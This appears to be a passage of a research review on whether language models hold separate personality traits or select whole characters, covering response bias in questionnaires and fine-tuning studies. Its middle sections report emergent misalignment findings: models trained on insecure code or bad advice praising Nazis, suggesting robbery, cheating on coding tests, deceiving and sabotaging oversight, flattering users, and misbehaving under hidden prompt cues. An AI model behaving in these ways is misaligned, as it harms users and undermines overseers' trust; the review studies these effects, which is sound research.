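where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the bias and $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the variance of the trait. A positive correlation means that respondents differ more in bias than in the trait. With enough items to average out the noise, each average has a variance of $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_\theta^2$, so a correlation of $\rho$ implies that bias accounts for a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the differences between respondents.

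Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 chat models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. For each of the five traits, they correlated the average answer on forward items, where agreement indicates the trait, with the average answer on reverse items, where agreement indicates its opposite. The correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Bias, the tendency to agree or disagree regardless of what an item says, therefore accounted for 9–16% of the differences between people and 81–90% of the differences between models.

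Five of the models gave the same number for every item. Without them, the correlations were somewhat lower but still positive, between +0.55 and +0.74. Models sometimes misread negated sentences, which could have produced the result if many of the reverse items contained negations. However, dropping the negated items changed little. The ten proprietary models showed less bias than the open ones but still more than the average person.

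Behavioural tests had the same problem. When choosing between lotteries, a model may prefer whichever option is labelled B, so it will look like a risk-taker if the risky option always has that label. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, the more evenly a test balanced regular and reverse items, the less consistent the models' answers were (a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people). Models looked more consistent than people on tests with almost no reverse items, but their consistency almost disappeared on fully balanced tests.

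These results are very damaging for studies that rank models by personality, but they are weaker evidence about what models can do when asked to play a character. Meyer and colleagues tested every model in its default state, and post-trained assistants resemble one another. If the trait variance among them is 0.06 and the bias variance is 0.36, bias accounts for 86% of the differences. If the same models played a wide range of characters, and the trait variance rose to 1 while the bias variance stayed the same, bias would account for 26%. Researchers could test this by calculating the forward-reverse correlation across prompted characters. The 275 characters in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* would suit this test well because the paper uses balanced scales.

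### Would the shared component survive?

Response bias could produce a component like the one Plisiecki and colleagues found, even if every questionnaire had equal numbers of forward and reverse items. Adding up all the raw answers to such a questionnaire cancels the trait and leaves the bias, while subtracting the reverse answers from the forward ones does the opposite. Under the equation above, the first principal component is whichever of these two quantities varies more between respondents. In people it would be the trait, and in the 56 models it would be the bias. Plisiecki and colleagues derived the weights from the answers, so many of their 45 scores could measure the same response bias.

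Some of their own data suggest that the component reflects a general habit of agreeing with statements. The statement most strongly correlated with the component, at 0.83, is about seldom changing one's opinion once it is formed, and "I consider the people I work with to be my friends" correlates at 0.81. Neither is about distress, and a habit of agreeing would explain both correlations. But that habit alone should raise agreement with flattering and unflattering statements alike, whereas the component goes mainly with unflattering ones. Even this isn't decisive, because a habit of agreeing can do little to raise agreement with flattering statements that nearly every assistant already accepts.

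Nobody appears to have removed the bias from the 45 scores and recalculated the 47.1%, and doing so with the existing answers would be hard. In the follow-up, agreeing raised the score on 226 of the statements most specific to distress and lowered it on only 14. The distress dimension in those data correlated at 0.89 with a measure of general agreement.

Plisiecki and colleagues made a partial check with the new questionnaire in their follow-up. It has one scale for distress and flaws, and another for warmth, absorption in stories and a sense of meaning. Some extra items come in contradictory pairs, such as feeling anxious and feeling relaxed, so a model that agrees with both probably has a habit of agreeing. Among 183 open models, the two scales correlated at 0.36, but the correlation fell to 0.03 after the researchers adjusted for the contradictory pairs. They caution that there are only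 four such items and that a statistical adjustment doesn't fully remove a bias.

One part of the original interpretation held up better after adjusting for agreement bias. The lower a model's own distress score, the more its agreement with distress statements tended to rise when it played a human, and the adjustment only weakened this correlation from −0.67 to −0.62. The correlation is partly built in, because the rise is measured from the model's own score. But the results suggest that agreement bias explains why distress and warmth seemed to belong to one dimension, and that models still really differ in how willing they are to claim distress.

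Meyer and colleagues' correction would also leave social desirability in place. A model that gives socially desirable answers agrees that it keeps its cool and denies that it worries, so it answers the two kinds of item in opposite directions, which their equation counts as part of the trait. Social desirability could therefore still link many trait scores after the correction, and a defender of character selection could reasonably say that this tendency is part of the Assistant character.

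In 67 pairs of base models and their post-trained versions, the warmth score rose after post-training in 62, by 0.20 on average. The distress score rose by only 0.04 on average, with large changes in both directions. Once the researchers adjusted for agreement, the changes in the two scores were uncorrelated (−0.03). In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the distress score fell from 0.47 to 0.08, while the warmth score went only from 0.49 to 0.47. In OLMo 2 13B, both scores rose, distress from 0.24 to 0.48 and warmth from 0.14 to 0.65. Base models had to answer in a different format, so some of these changes may not come from training.

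These pairs are evidence against the idea that characters vary only along a single line from good to bad. They fit separate traits well, since companies could differ in how much they train for warmth and how much they restrict talk of distress. They are also compatible with character selection, because a choice among several characters can vary in more than one direction, as the latent profile model showed. But they would support character selection only if someone had said beforehand which characters each company's training selects.

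### Many respondents from one model

Differences in training, rewards and answering habits complicate comparisons between models. Serapio-García and colleagues avoided the first two by simulating all their respondents with one model at a time. Their 1,250 profiles were in effect 50 characters, each tested 25 times under slightly different conditions.

In the best models tested, two questionnaires for the same trait agreed across these profiles. If the aquarium blogger scores as more agreeable than the next character on both, something in the prompt affects both questionnaires in the same way. It could be what the model infers about people who keep aquariums, or it could be the phrasing or answer format, if some phrasings or formats make the model more inclined to agree.

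Their check of discriminant validity, which compares same-trait with different-trait correlations, guards against a bias that affects all scales equally, but not against one that affects some more than others. Suppose both agreeableness scales have 80% forward items and both conscientiousness scales are balanced. Differences in the tendency to agree would make the two agreeableness scales rise and fall together but leave agreeableness and conscientiousness uncorrelated. The check could then show a large gap between the two kinds of correlation for agreeableness, even with no difference in the trait. Meyer and colleagues list this study among those whose results researchers should re-examine with balanced items.

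If the results hold up after that, the trait scores carry different information about these 50 characters. This would rule out the idea that a model has only one dimension, running from nice to nasty. It wouldn't show that the traits are separate dispositions, because a model that selects whole characters would also give a peanut-allergic blogger and a retired teacher different profiles. Nobody wrote the biographies to range from good to bad characters, so there was also little reason for them to line up that way.

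In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen based the characters on 272 real people instead of inventing them. They gave a model each person's answers on one psychological scale and asked it to predict that person's answers on six others. Across 14 models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, the predicted answers reproduced the human pattern of correlations between scales, but the correlations were stronger than in the human data, even after the researchers corrected the human figures for measurement error.

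So models do use one trait as evidence about others, which is the weak version of the claim about characters. The exaggeration is weaker evidence, because anyone who makes a best guess from limited information will exaggerate correlations. A best guess leaves out the ways in which individuals depart from the trend. If anxious people are on average a little less sociable, a forecaster who knows only people's anxiety scores will predict low sociability for every anxious person, including those who are very sociable. A model playing a character from a short description has to fill in the unstated traits in much the same way, so its characters will be more uniform than real people and their traits will be more strongly correlated.

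### The experimenter's choice of characters

The highest correlations are among the dark traits, which include narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee et al., 2025) reported correlations of 0.97 and 0.95 among these traits on TRAIT, a test that asks models how they would act in everyday situations. At 0.97, one score accounts for 94% of the variance in the other. Correlations this high might reflect a single "dark" disposition, or one stock villain character.

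But a suitable set of cases can easily produce such a figure. Suppose a helpful assistant picks the narcissistic answer in 5% of situations and the psychopathic answer in 5%, a villain picks each in 80%, and each rate varies by about 6 percentage points around its average. With equal numbers of assistants and villains, the two traits correlate at 0.97 or 0.98, even though they are unrelated within each group. Adding as many harmless show-offs as there are villains, each as narcissistic as a villain but no more psychopathic than an assistant, lowers the correlation to 0.49. A correlation near 1 may therefore mean that the model can't separate the two traits, or that the cases included nobody like the show-off.

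Writing more descriptions may not solve this, because the model may not turn them into different characters. *The Chameleon's Limit* reports that prompted characters collapse into a few types. If 1,000 descriptions produce only three types, the correlation is in effect based on three cases, and a statistical test that uses a sample size of 1,000 will greatly overstate the certainty of the result.

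A model that selects from a small stock of familiar characters would be expected to show collapse, but so could a model that portrays unusual characters badly and slips back into its default behaviour. The traits that a description leaves out can help distinguish these explanations too. On those traits, a model that slips back into its defaults should make the judge, the nurse and the bully all more like the Assistant, rather than more like familiar judges, nurses and bullies.

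Researchers who correlate traits across prompted characters influence the result twice, when they choose which characters to describe and when they accept that the model has portrayed them. They can check the first influence by repeating the analysis with a very different set of characters, including incongruous ones such as an honest bully. They can check the second by having people read what the model writes in each role, without seeing the description, and say which characters they can tell apart. If honesty and warmth still correlate strongly on balanced questionnaires among the characters readers can tell apart, the correlation is more likely to come from the model than from the researchers' choice of characters.

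## Training one trait and watching the others

The main weakness of correlations is that they depend on which cases a researcher compares. Training experiments avoid this. A researcher trains one copy of a model on examples of some behaviour and another copy on matched examples without it, then measures traits that the examples weren't about. If the copies differ in those traits by more than chance would explain, the difference in the examples caused it.

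### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025, and *Nature* published an account of it in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes the user hadn't asked for. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This effect is called emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means roughly harmful or ill-intentioned. Betley and colleagues did not find it when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

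Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the training with four models and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Every copy answered eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers:

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
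| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The security holes account for the whole drop in the GPT models. In the Qwen models, training on secure code also lowered the score, so fine-tuning on code, secure or not, causes part of the drop. The last figure is less reliable than it looks, because the judge could score only 140 of that model's 240 answers.

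Training a model to give bad advice in one field can also make it misbehave in others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-4o, each on wrong answers in one of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on correct advice showed no misalignment. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, such as telling people never to see a doctor.

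Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and a grader rewards the wrong ones. A reward carries far less information than a written answer, so they suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. References to a "bad boy" persona appeared in the reasoning of some models trained this way.

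Not every model reacts like this. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Turner and colleagues that, in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, insecure code causes emergent misalignment only in the versions specialized for coding. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful examples cause more misalignment than others, and that the worst examples differ between models. Character selection is compatible with these results, since models may have learned different things about who writes bad code, but it didn't predict which models would be affected.

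The character-selection reading explains these behaviours by the updating described earlier, in which unrequested security holes make malicious characters more likely. The separate-traits view has more trouble explaining them. The training examples contained no Nazis and no medical advice, so someone who holds it has to attribute all these behaviours to one general trait, such as a willingness to harm. That explanation is possible, and a single misalignment score can't refute it.

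### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting tests this reading. Developers add a request for the bad behaviour to the training examples, then leave the request out when they use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure-code training example. When tested without the sentence, the trained model still wrote insecure code, but its misbehaviour elsewhere almost disappeared. A prompt saying that the model's code often has a subtle error also worked, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention the error failed. So the meaning of the instruction matters, and changing the prompt between training and testing isn't enough. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found the same with other behaviours. Models trained on code that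 cheats its tests cheated less if the training prompts had asked for cheating, while unrelated instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#" worked much worse.

This is what character selection predicts, but there is a simpler explanation, which Tan and colleagues favour. Fine-tuning changes a network more when an example surprises it. If the model gives the trained answer with probability $p$, the push that one example exerts on the log-odds of that answer is proportional to

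$$1-p$$

An instruction that raises $p$ from 0.02 to 0.9 cuts the push, $1 - p$, from 0.98 to 0.1. Training then puts little pressure on the network to change its general behaviour, whether or not it represents any characters.

Tan and colleagues also showed that inoculation works on habits with no moral content. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were always both in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the sentence "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When they included an instruction to capitalize instead, it later answered in Spanish in ordinary letters. Inoculating against Spanish also made GPT-4.1 use capitals somewhat less, though this didn't happen in a smaller Qwen model.

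Wichers and colleagues tested whether instructions that bring out a behaviour more strongly before training also inoculate better against it. The correlations were 0.57 for both cheating on code and agreeing with users' mistakes, 0.69 for abusive replies, and 0.90 for a false pattern in restaurant reviews. The surprise explanation predicts this directly. Character selection predicts a similar result, because an instruction that almost everyone would follow makes the behaviour both likely and uninformative about character.

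In one experiment that does involve characters, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" answers in Spanish. In later training on capitalized Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than an instruction to capitalize. A character's name can therefore serve as the explanation. But Bob had only one trait, so the model may have treated his name as another word for Spanish.

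Researchers could test these explanations by writing two requests for insecure code, one for a class on finding bugs and one for robbing an ex-husband, and adjusting the wording until the untrained model complies with both equally often. The surprise explanation predicts that training on either request will spread equally little to other traits. Character selection predicts that training on the robbery request will spread more, because helping with a robbery is stronger evidence of the helper's character.

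Other results suggest that inoculation doesn't fix the Assistant's character. Tan and colleagues found that the system prompt "You write secure code" could bring the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the inoculation prompt could do the same, even if they were innocent or had the opposite meaning. They also re-examined the models trained on insecure code for education and found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test questions contained cues from training.

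*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) inoculated a model with a made-up word and then told it that it was in "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode. All three cues raised misalignment, though none contained the made-up word. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when the model's internal activity is closer to its activity under the inoculation prompt. Comparing internal activity predicted this effect better than comparing the text alone.

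Dubiński and colleagues suggest that such models learn "conditional personas". A choice of character can depend on context, but a promise of secure code should make a saboteur *less* likely, so the model seems to have linked the saboteur to a kind of prompt rather than to what the prompt means. This looks more like the learned switching rules of the router view than inference about a person.

The same thing happens without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat, and fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. When they used a system prompt to request the answer inside a Python template, 25.0% were misaligned. The model would have scored nearly perfectly on a character test that used only ordinary prompts.

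### A toxic persona inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the character itself in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most after harmful training. Then they steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

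The strongest feature, called the "toxic persona", responds most in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. That activity rose even when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

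Wang and colleagues searched for features that cause misalignment, so finding one is unsurprising. Their more interesting finding is that the feature responds to a type of character. But a feature for nastiness would also respond to nasty people's speech, so the evidence doesn't quite justify the name "persona."

Their other results are evidence against a single evil character. Several of the ten features concern sarcasm or satire. Steering with the toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violations of privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. No trained model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by steering with any single feature.

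Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. The latent profile model predicts this sort of difference, because cartoonish advice is better evidence that the writer is joking than that the writer means harm. However, the obviously wrong examples were absurd, so the models trained on them may simply have learned to write absurd answers. The comparison also used only one training run per dataset.

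Chen, Arditi and colleagues took a different route in *Persona vectors* (2025). As Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, describe it, they gave a model an evil system prompt and then a kind one, and subtracted the average internal activity:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{evil}}-\bar h_{\text{kind}}$$

A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. Researchers can measure how far training moves a model along this vector. Chen and colleagues reported that narrow fine-tuning caused broad shifts in persona, which could explain emergent misalignment.

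This method can detect spillover, but researchers can't easily use it to identify which trait has changed. Evil characters usually differ from kind ones in honesty, warmth and patience as well, and the subtraction keeps all of these differences. A model that became colder without becoming more malicious could therefore move along the "evil" vector. To show that training one trait has changed another, researchers need separate behavioural scores for both, or vectors from characters that differ in only one respect.

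### Warmth and flattery

Training a model to have a benign trait can have side effects. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in 2025 that training language models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users and flatter them. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, cite this as a case in which training a style amplified sycophancy.

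Many people in fiction and on the internet are kind, soothing and unwilling to tell anyone that they are wrong, and training for warmth could make the Assistant more like them. But two linked traits would explain the result equally well. Correcting someone can hurt their feelings, so a warmer assistant may avoid it for that reason alone. The warmer training examples may also have contained more agreement.

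Asking plain factual questions, such as the boiling point of ethanol, without expressing any opinion or feelings would help tell these explanations apart. If warmth lowers accuracy by making corrections unpleasant, accuracy should fall mainly when the user is wrong or upset. If the model has become a pleasant but careless character, it should also make more mistakes on the plain questions. Training that simply damaged the model should also increase these mistakes, so the comparison needs a control model trained in another style.

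In a small experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which a user proposes a solution to a maths problem and the model praises the user, confirms the solution and works through it. The users in the training data were always right, so the model also learned to agree with users who were wrong. The researchers repeated the training with different instructions added. Most instructions to assume that the user was correct reduced this false agreement. Instructions to praise the user mostly left it unchanged or made it worse, but they reduced the amount of praise.

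So changing one sentence in the training prompts separated praise from false agreement, which go together in flatterers. This suggests that an agreeable manner and a willingness to endorse mistakes can change independently. But the evidence comes from a very small model, and the method was fragile. Replacing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" with "Respond as if the above solution is correct" removed much of the benefit.

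### Narrow changes are possible but harder

Li and colleagues summarize *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) as arguing that it is easier to make a model broadly misaligned than to make it misbehave only on the trained task.

Suppose a network is trained to give bad medical advice. It could learn to give bad advice in general, or only on medical questions. The second solution needs an extra condition, and training on purely medical questions doesn't reward the network for learning it. Tan and colleagues mention the related idea that the general solution may be more stable.

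This asymmetry helps explain why spillover is common, but it doesn't favour the character view in particular, because a general trait of harmfulness is also simpler than harmfulness with a condition attached. The asymmetry does count against a version of the separate-traits view in which training changes only what the examples show.

A model can have one bad habit without being broadly misaligned. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models kept writing insecure code but hardly misbehaved elsewhere. Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned model on good examples. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. At the end of training, though, the model retrained on health advice kept some of its original habit and was still more likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on secure code.

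If the insecure code came only from a malicious character, removing that character should also have removed the code. Perhaps the training taught both a character and a coding habit. But the low scores may also understate how misaligned the retrained models are, since Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment under code-related prompts after retraining on 10,000 examples of helpful chat.

Spillover can also be partial. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding tasks and found no broad misalignment on their main test, but more deception and sabotage of oversight. If a single willingness to harm were behind these changes, the main score should have risen too. The result fits a familiar character, the cheat who lies to avoid getting caught, but it also fits the separate-traits explanation that cheating and lying about it are closely related skills.

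### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, not a change of persona. On their account, a model behaves as it did in training when a new question resembles the training questions.

To test this, they collected 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before the harmful training, they recorded the model's internal activity on each prompt and measured its distance from the average activity on the training prompts. After the training, GPT-5.4 rated how harmful the model's answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. For the same models without harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07.

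These correlations come from groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, so individual answers are less predictable than you would expect from a correlation of −0.73. For bad medical, financial and sports advice, but not for insecure code, prompts near the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

Li and colleagues then compared training with prompting. They told untrained models to act evil and found an average correlation of only −0.08 between distance and harmfulness, which they take as evidence that harmful training isn't a switch to an evil persona. But the average hides large differences:

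| Model | After training on insecure code | With an evil system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.65 | −0.66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.84 | +0.69 |

In OLMo, the effects of an evil persona followed distance as closely as those of harmful training did. The difference is clear in the other three models, and it rules out a uniform switch to an evil character in every conversation.

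The model's choice of character could still depend on the question. Suppose the odds that it portrays a saboteur start at 1 to 99, and training multiplies them by 50 for questions similar to the training data but only by 2 for distant ones. The model then portrays the saboteur in 34% of conversations about similar questions and 2% of those about distant ones. On this account, distance from the training data explains where the misbehaviour appears, and the character explains why it takes forms that were absent from training. For example, distance alone doesn't explain why a model trained to write bad Python would answer a question about making money as a bank robber might, rather than with more bad Python.

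Another result from Li and colleagues is harder to fit with character selection. They rewrote some of the training data without changing its content, for example by turning bad medical advice into a programming function that returned the same advice. The code versions caused much less misalignment than the advice versions, with an average drop of 52.5%, though giving dangerous advice presumably reflects the same character in either format. A defender could say that the function looks like an exercise, but this explanation would be more convincing if it had been offered before the experiment.

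Training on bad medical advice and training on insecure code also had different internal effects in OLMo, so the two do not select the same malicious character. Li and colleagues removed the direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice, and its rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.48% to 1.30%. When they instead removed the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.28%.

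### Damage to the characters themselves

Harmful training may also make a model worse at portraying characters. Costa and Vicente call this *persona-model collapse*. They had models play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. Each character answered every question ten times.

GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme answers 19% of the time before training, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. So more than half of the increase also occurs with harmless training. On a Big Five questionnaire, however, extreme answers rose from 30% to 60% after insecure code and fell slightly, to 27%, after secure code. The harmful examples clearly have their own effect, but its size depends on the questionnaire.

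Characters also became less consistent. In GPT-4o, a character's ten answers to the same question differed by at least four points in none of 3,000 cases before training, 2 after training on secure code, and 109 after training on insecure code. Across the four models, a measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code.

After training on insecure code, none of the models showed a statistically detectable loss on a test of general knowledge. GPT-4o also answered all 300 questions correctly in a simple task with the same response format, and its open-ended answers remained coherent. The Qwen models' open-ended answers, however, became much less coherent after both kinds of training.

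Costa and Vicente also examined how Qwen3-235B represents 1,000 characters internally. After training on insecure code, the representations in the last layer varied along 10.5% fewer effective dimensions, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code. This is weak support for collapse, because the gap averaged only half a percentage point across all 94 layers and there was one training run of each kind.

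The comparison with toxic characters is more informative. Untrained models playing toxic characters gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, rated nearly everything highly, including care and fairness. If training had simply selected those toxic characters, the ratings should have been similar. However, a more devious character might claim to value fairness, and a stronger tendency to agree could also raise every rating.

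Collapse, in which a network can no longer keep its characters apart, complicates both the separate-traits view and the character-selection view. Honesty, warmth and patience may all change even if the traits aren't linked and no new character has been selected. Extreme answers can also make differences between characters look larger on every trait. Costa and Vicente suggest training a model on harmful examples while also training it to keep its original answers when it plays other characters. If the Assistant still becomes misaligned, the change in its character doesn't depend on collapse.

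### One trait across many topics

Mukherjee and colleagues studied how far a trained behaviour spreads from one subject to others. They trained five models, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon families, to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and tested them on subjects such as cooking and home repairs. They did the same with sycophancy, training on legal or medical questions. They used a judge model to count how often each behaviour appeared.

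This measures one trait across topics. It shows whether a model that gives unsafe medical advice also gives unsafe cooking advice, but not whether it is also rude or dishonest.

For a given pair of topics, the results from different models and training settings fell close to a single line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}})=\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here $p$ is the rate of the behaviour in each topic, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With made-up values of −0.5 for $\alpha$ and 0.6 for $\beta$, a model that gives unsafe advice 50% of the time in the trained topic will do so 31% of the time in the new one. If the rate in the trained topic is 84%, the rate in the new one is 54%.

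Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the line. Training less would therefore reduce the spread, but it would also weaken the trained behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the lines to four models and used them to predict the fifth. The predictions accounted for a median of 94% of the variance for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. OLMo was an exception in one pair of topics, with a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

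Sycophancy was about as common in new topics as in the trained one. We would expect this if training makes the model portray a flatterer in a certain share of conversations, whatever the topic. We would also expect it if sycophancy were a separate trait that applies to every topic, so the experiment can't show which view is right. Unsafe advice spread less completely to other topics, so a score from medical questions alone would exaggerate how unsafe the model is on them.

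The spread of unsafe advice also depended on which layers of the network the researchers trained. When they trained models on medicine and tested them on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 if they changed only the first three layers and 0.37 if they changed only the last three. Training the last layers gave a shallower slope in all ten pairs of topics. Once models had learned the behaviour well, those trained in the last layers gave less unsafe advice in new topics than those trained in the first layers, at the same rate of unsafe advice in the trained topic. The choice of layers made no difference for sycophancy.

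When Mukherjee and colleagues steered one of the Qwen models instead of training it, the middle layers produced the most unsafe advice, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The layers where a behaviour is easiest to switch on are evidently not the ones that determine how far training spreads it. This counts against the idea that the early layers hold the general character and the late layers only its expression in a topic.

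## Traits and characters in the network's internal activity

Training experiments show that traits can change together, but not how the network connects them. Researchers can look for the connection by checking whether the network's patterns of internal activity for two traits overlap. An overlap is hard to interpret, though, partly because psychologists have never fully agreed on what causes correlations between human traits.

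### Correlations in people or in descriptions of people

In 1966, Passini and Norman asked students who had spent less than fifteen minutes together, without talking, to rate one another's personalities. The ratings had much the same five factors as ratings by people who knew each other well. The students had hardly any evidence about whether a stranger was both tidy and responsible, so most of the correlation between such traits must have come from their own ideas about which traits go together.

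Shweder and D'Andrade argued in 1980 that even raters who know a person fill gaps in their memory with beliefs about which traits are alike, and so report correlations that were never in the person's behaviour. In the data they relied on, ratings from memory looked more like people's judgments of which trait words have similar meanings than like records of behaviour made on the spot.

Critics objected that those records may hide real correlations, because an observer who has to file each act under one heading can't note that a remark was both friendly and helpful. They also pointed out that two trait words may seem alike because the traits occur together in people. In that case, a rater who relies on the meanings of words will often be right.

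A language model could learn the raters' beliefs whether or not they are true. A novelist who thinks that warm people are honest will write warm, honest characters, and a model has to learn this belief to predict the novel. The same goes for obituaries, gossip and letters of recommendation. But the training text also includes writing by the people being described, such as a charming fraudster's emails, and traits may be correlated differently there. A model might therefore predict one combination of traits when it describes a person and another when it writes as that person.

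Character selection works in either case, since it only requires the model to have learned some characters. But the difference matters to developers. Training an assistant for warmth might make it more honest just because writers associate the two traits, even if kind people are no more honest than anyone else. Researchers could test this with two traits that people believe go together but that are unrelated in good behavioural records. If training a model on one trait also strengthens the other, the belief is the likelier source of the link. Hsu and colleagues found that models exaggerate human correlations, which fits the idea that models inherit people's beliefs, but as we saw, anyone making best guesses would exaggerate them too.

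### Comparing two maps of traits

The test on Michael Corleone's dialogue was a small part of *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*. The paper mainly compares how people associate traits with one another and how one model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, represents those traits.

The human data came from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers placed fictional characters between opposites such as "cowardly" and "brave". The researchers averaged about 77 million ratings and calculated the correlation between every pair of traits across 2,000 characters. When they randomly split the volunteers in half, the two sets of correlations agreed almost perfectly, at 0.998, so the volunteers shared a very stable view of which traits go together. This agreement doesn't show that the view is accurate, and the researchers say they measured impressions of the characters, not their true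 dispositions.

The researchers computed a direction in the model's internal activity for each of 385 traits. They used scenarios in which people at opposite ends of a trait would act differently, and had the model respond as a character from each end. One prompt told the model that it was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. A second model threw out answers that didn't clearly show the trait. To get each trait's direction, the researchers subtracted the average internal activity at one end from the average at the other. They then correlated the directions with each other.

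Each of the 73,920 pairs of traits had a human correlation and a model correlation, and these two sets of numbers correlated at 0.77. Some of this agreement could come from near-synonyms, which any model competent in English would place close together. With pairs from the same cluster of near-synonyms excluded, the correlation was still 0.71. Agreement was worst on scales such as "Coke" versus "Pepsi", where most characters got ratings near the middle.

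The directions varied mainly along two axes. The first, which accounted for 37% of the variance, ran from ignorant, lazy and vague to knowledgeable, diligent and precise. The second, which accounted for 22%, ran from cold and cruel to warm and kind. In 1968, Rosenberg and colleagues found much the same two axes, one intellectual and one social, in people's judgments of trait words. But the model's map has more than two dimensions. It took 21 components to cover 90% of the variance, and agreement with the human map was still 0.61 after the researchers removed the largest component from every direction.

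The directions also worked on new text, though usually much less well than for Corleone (0.77). For 256 characters the model hadn't played when the researchers extracted the directions, the median correlation between inferred traits and human ratings was 0.40 on the 195 traits with the best agreement and 0.33 on all 385.

So this model has learned in some detail which traits people expect to find together. That is good evidence for the weak version of the claim about characters, at least in one fairly small model.

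### How much the characters' names contribute

The researchers repeated the comparison with different prompts on the 220 traits for which every prompt gave usable answers:

| Prompt | Agreement with the human map |
|---|---|
| Trait only | 0.635 |
| Character's name only | 0.707 |
| Character's name and trait | 0.775 |

Some prompts included names partly because the model often wouldn't act out a bad trait without them. When the prompt gave only the trait, 18 of 54 scales with a harmful end produced too few clear examples of that end. None did when the prompt gave both the name and the trait. But those 18 scales aren't among the 220, so refusals can explain the gap in the table only if they also weakened the directions for the remaining traits.

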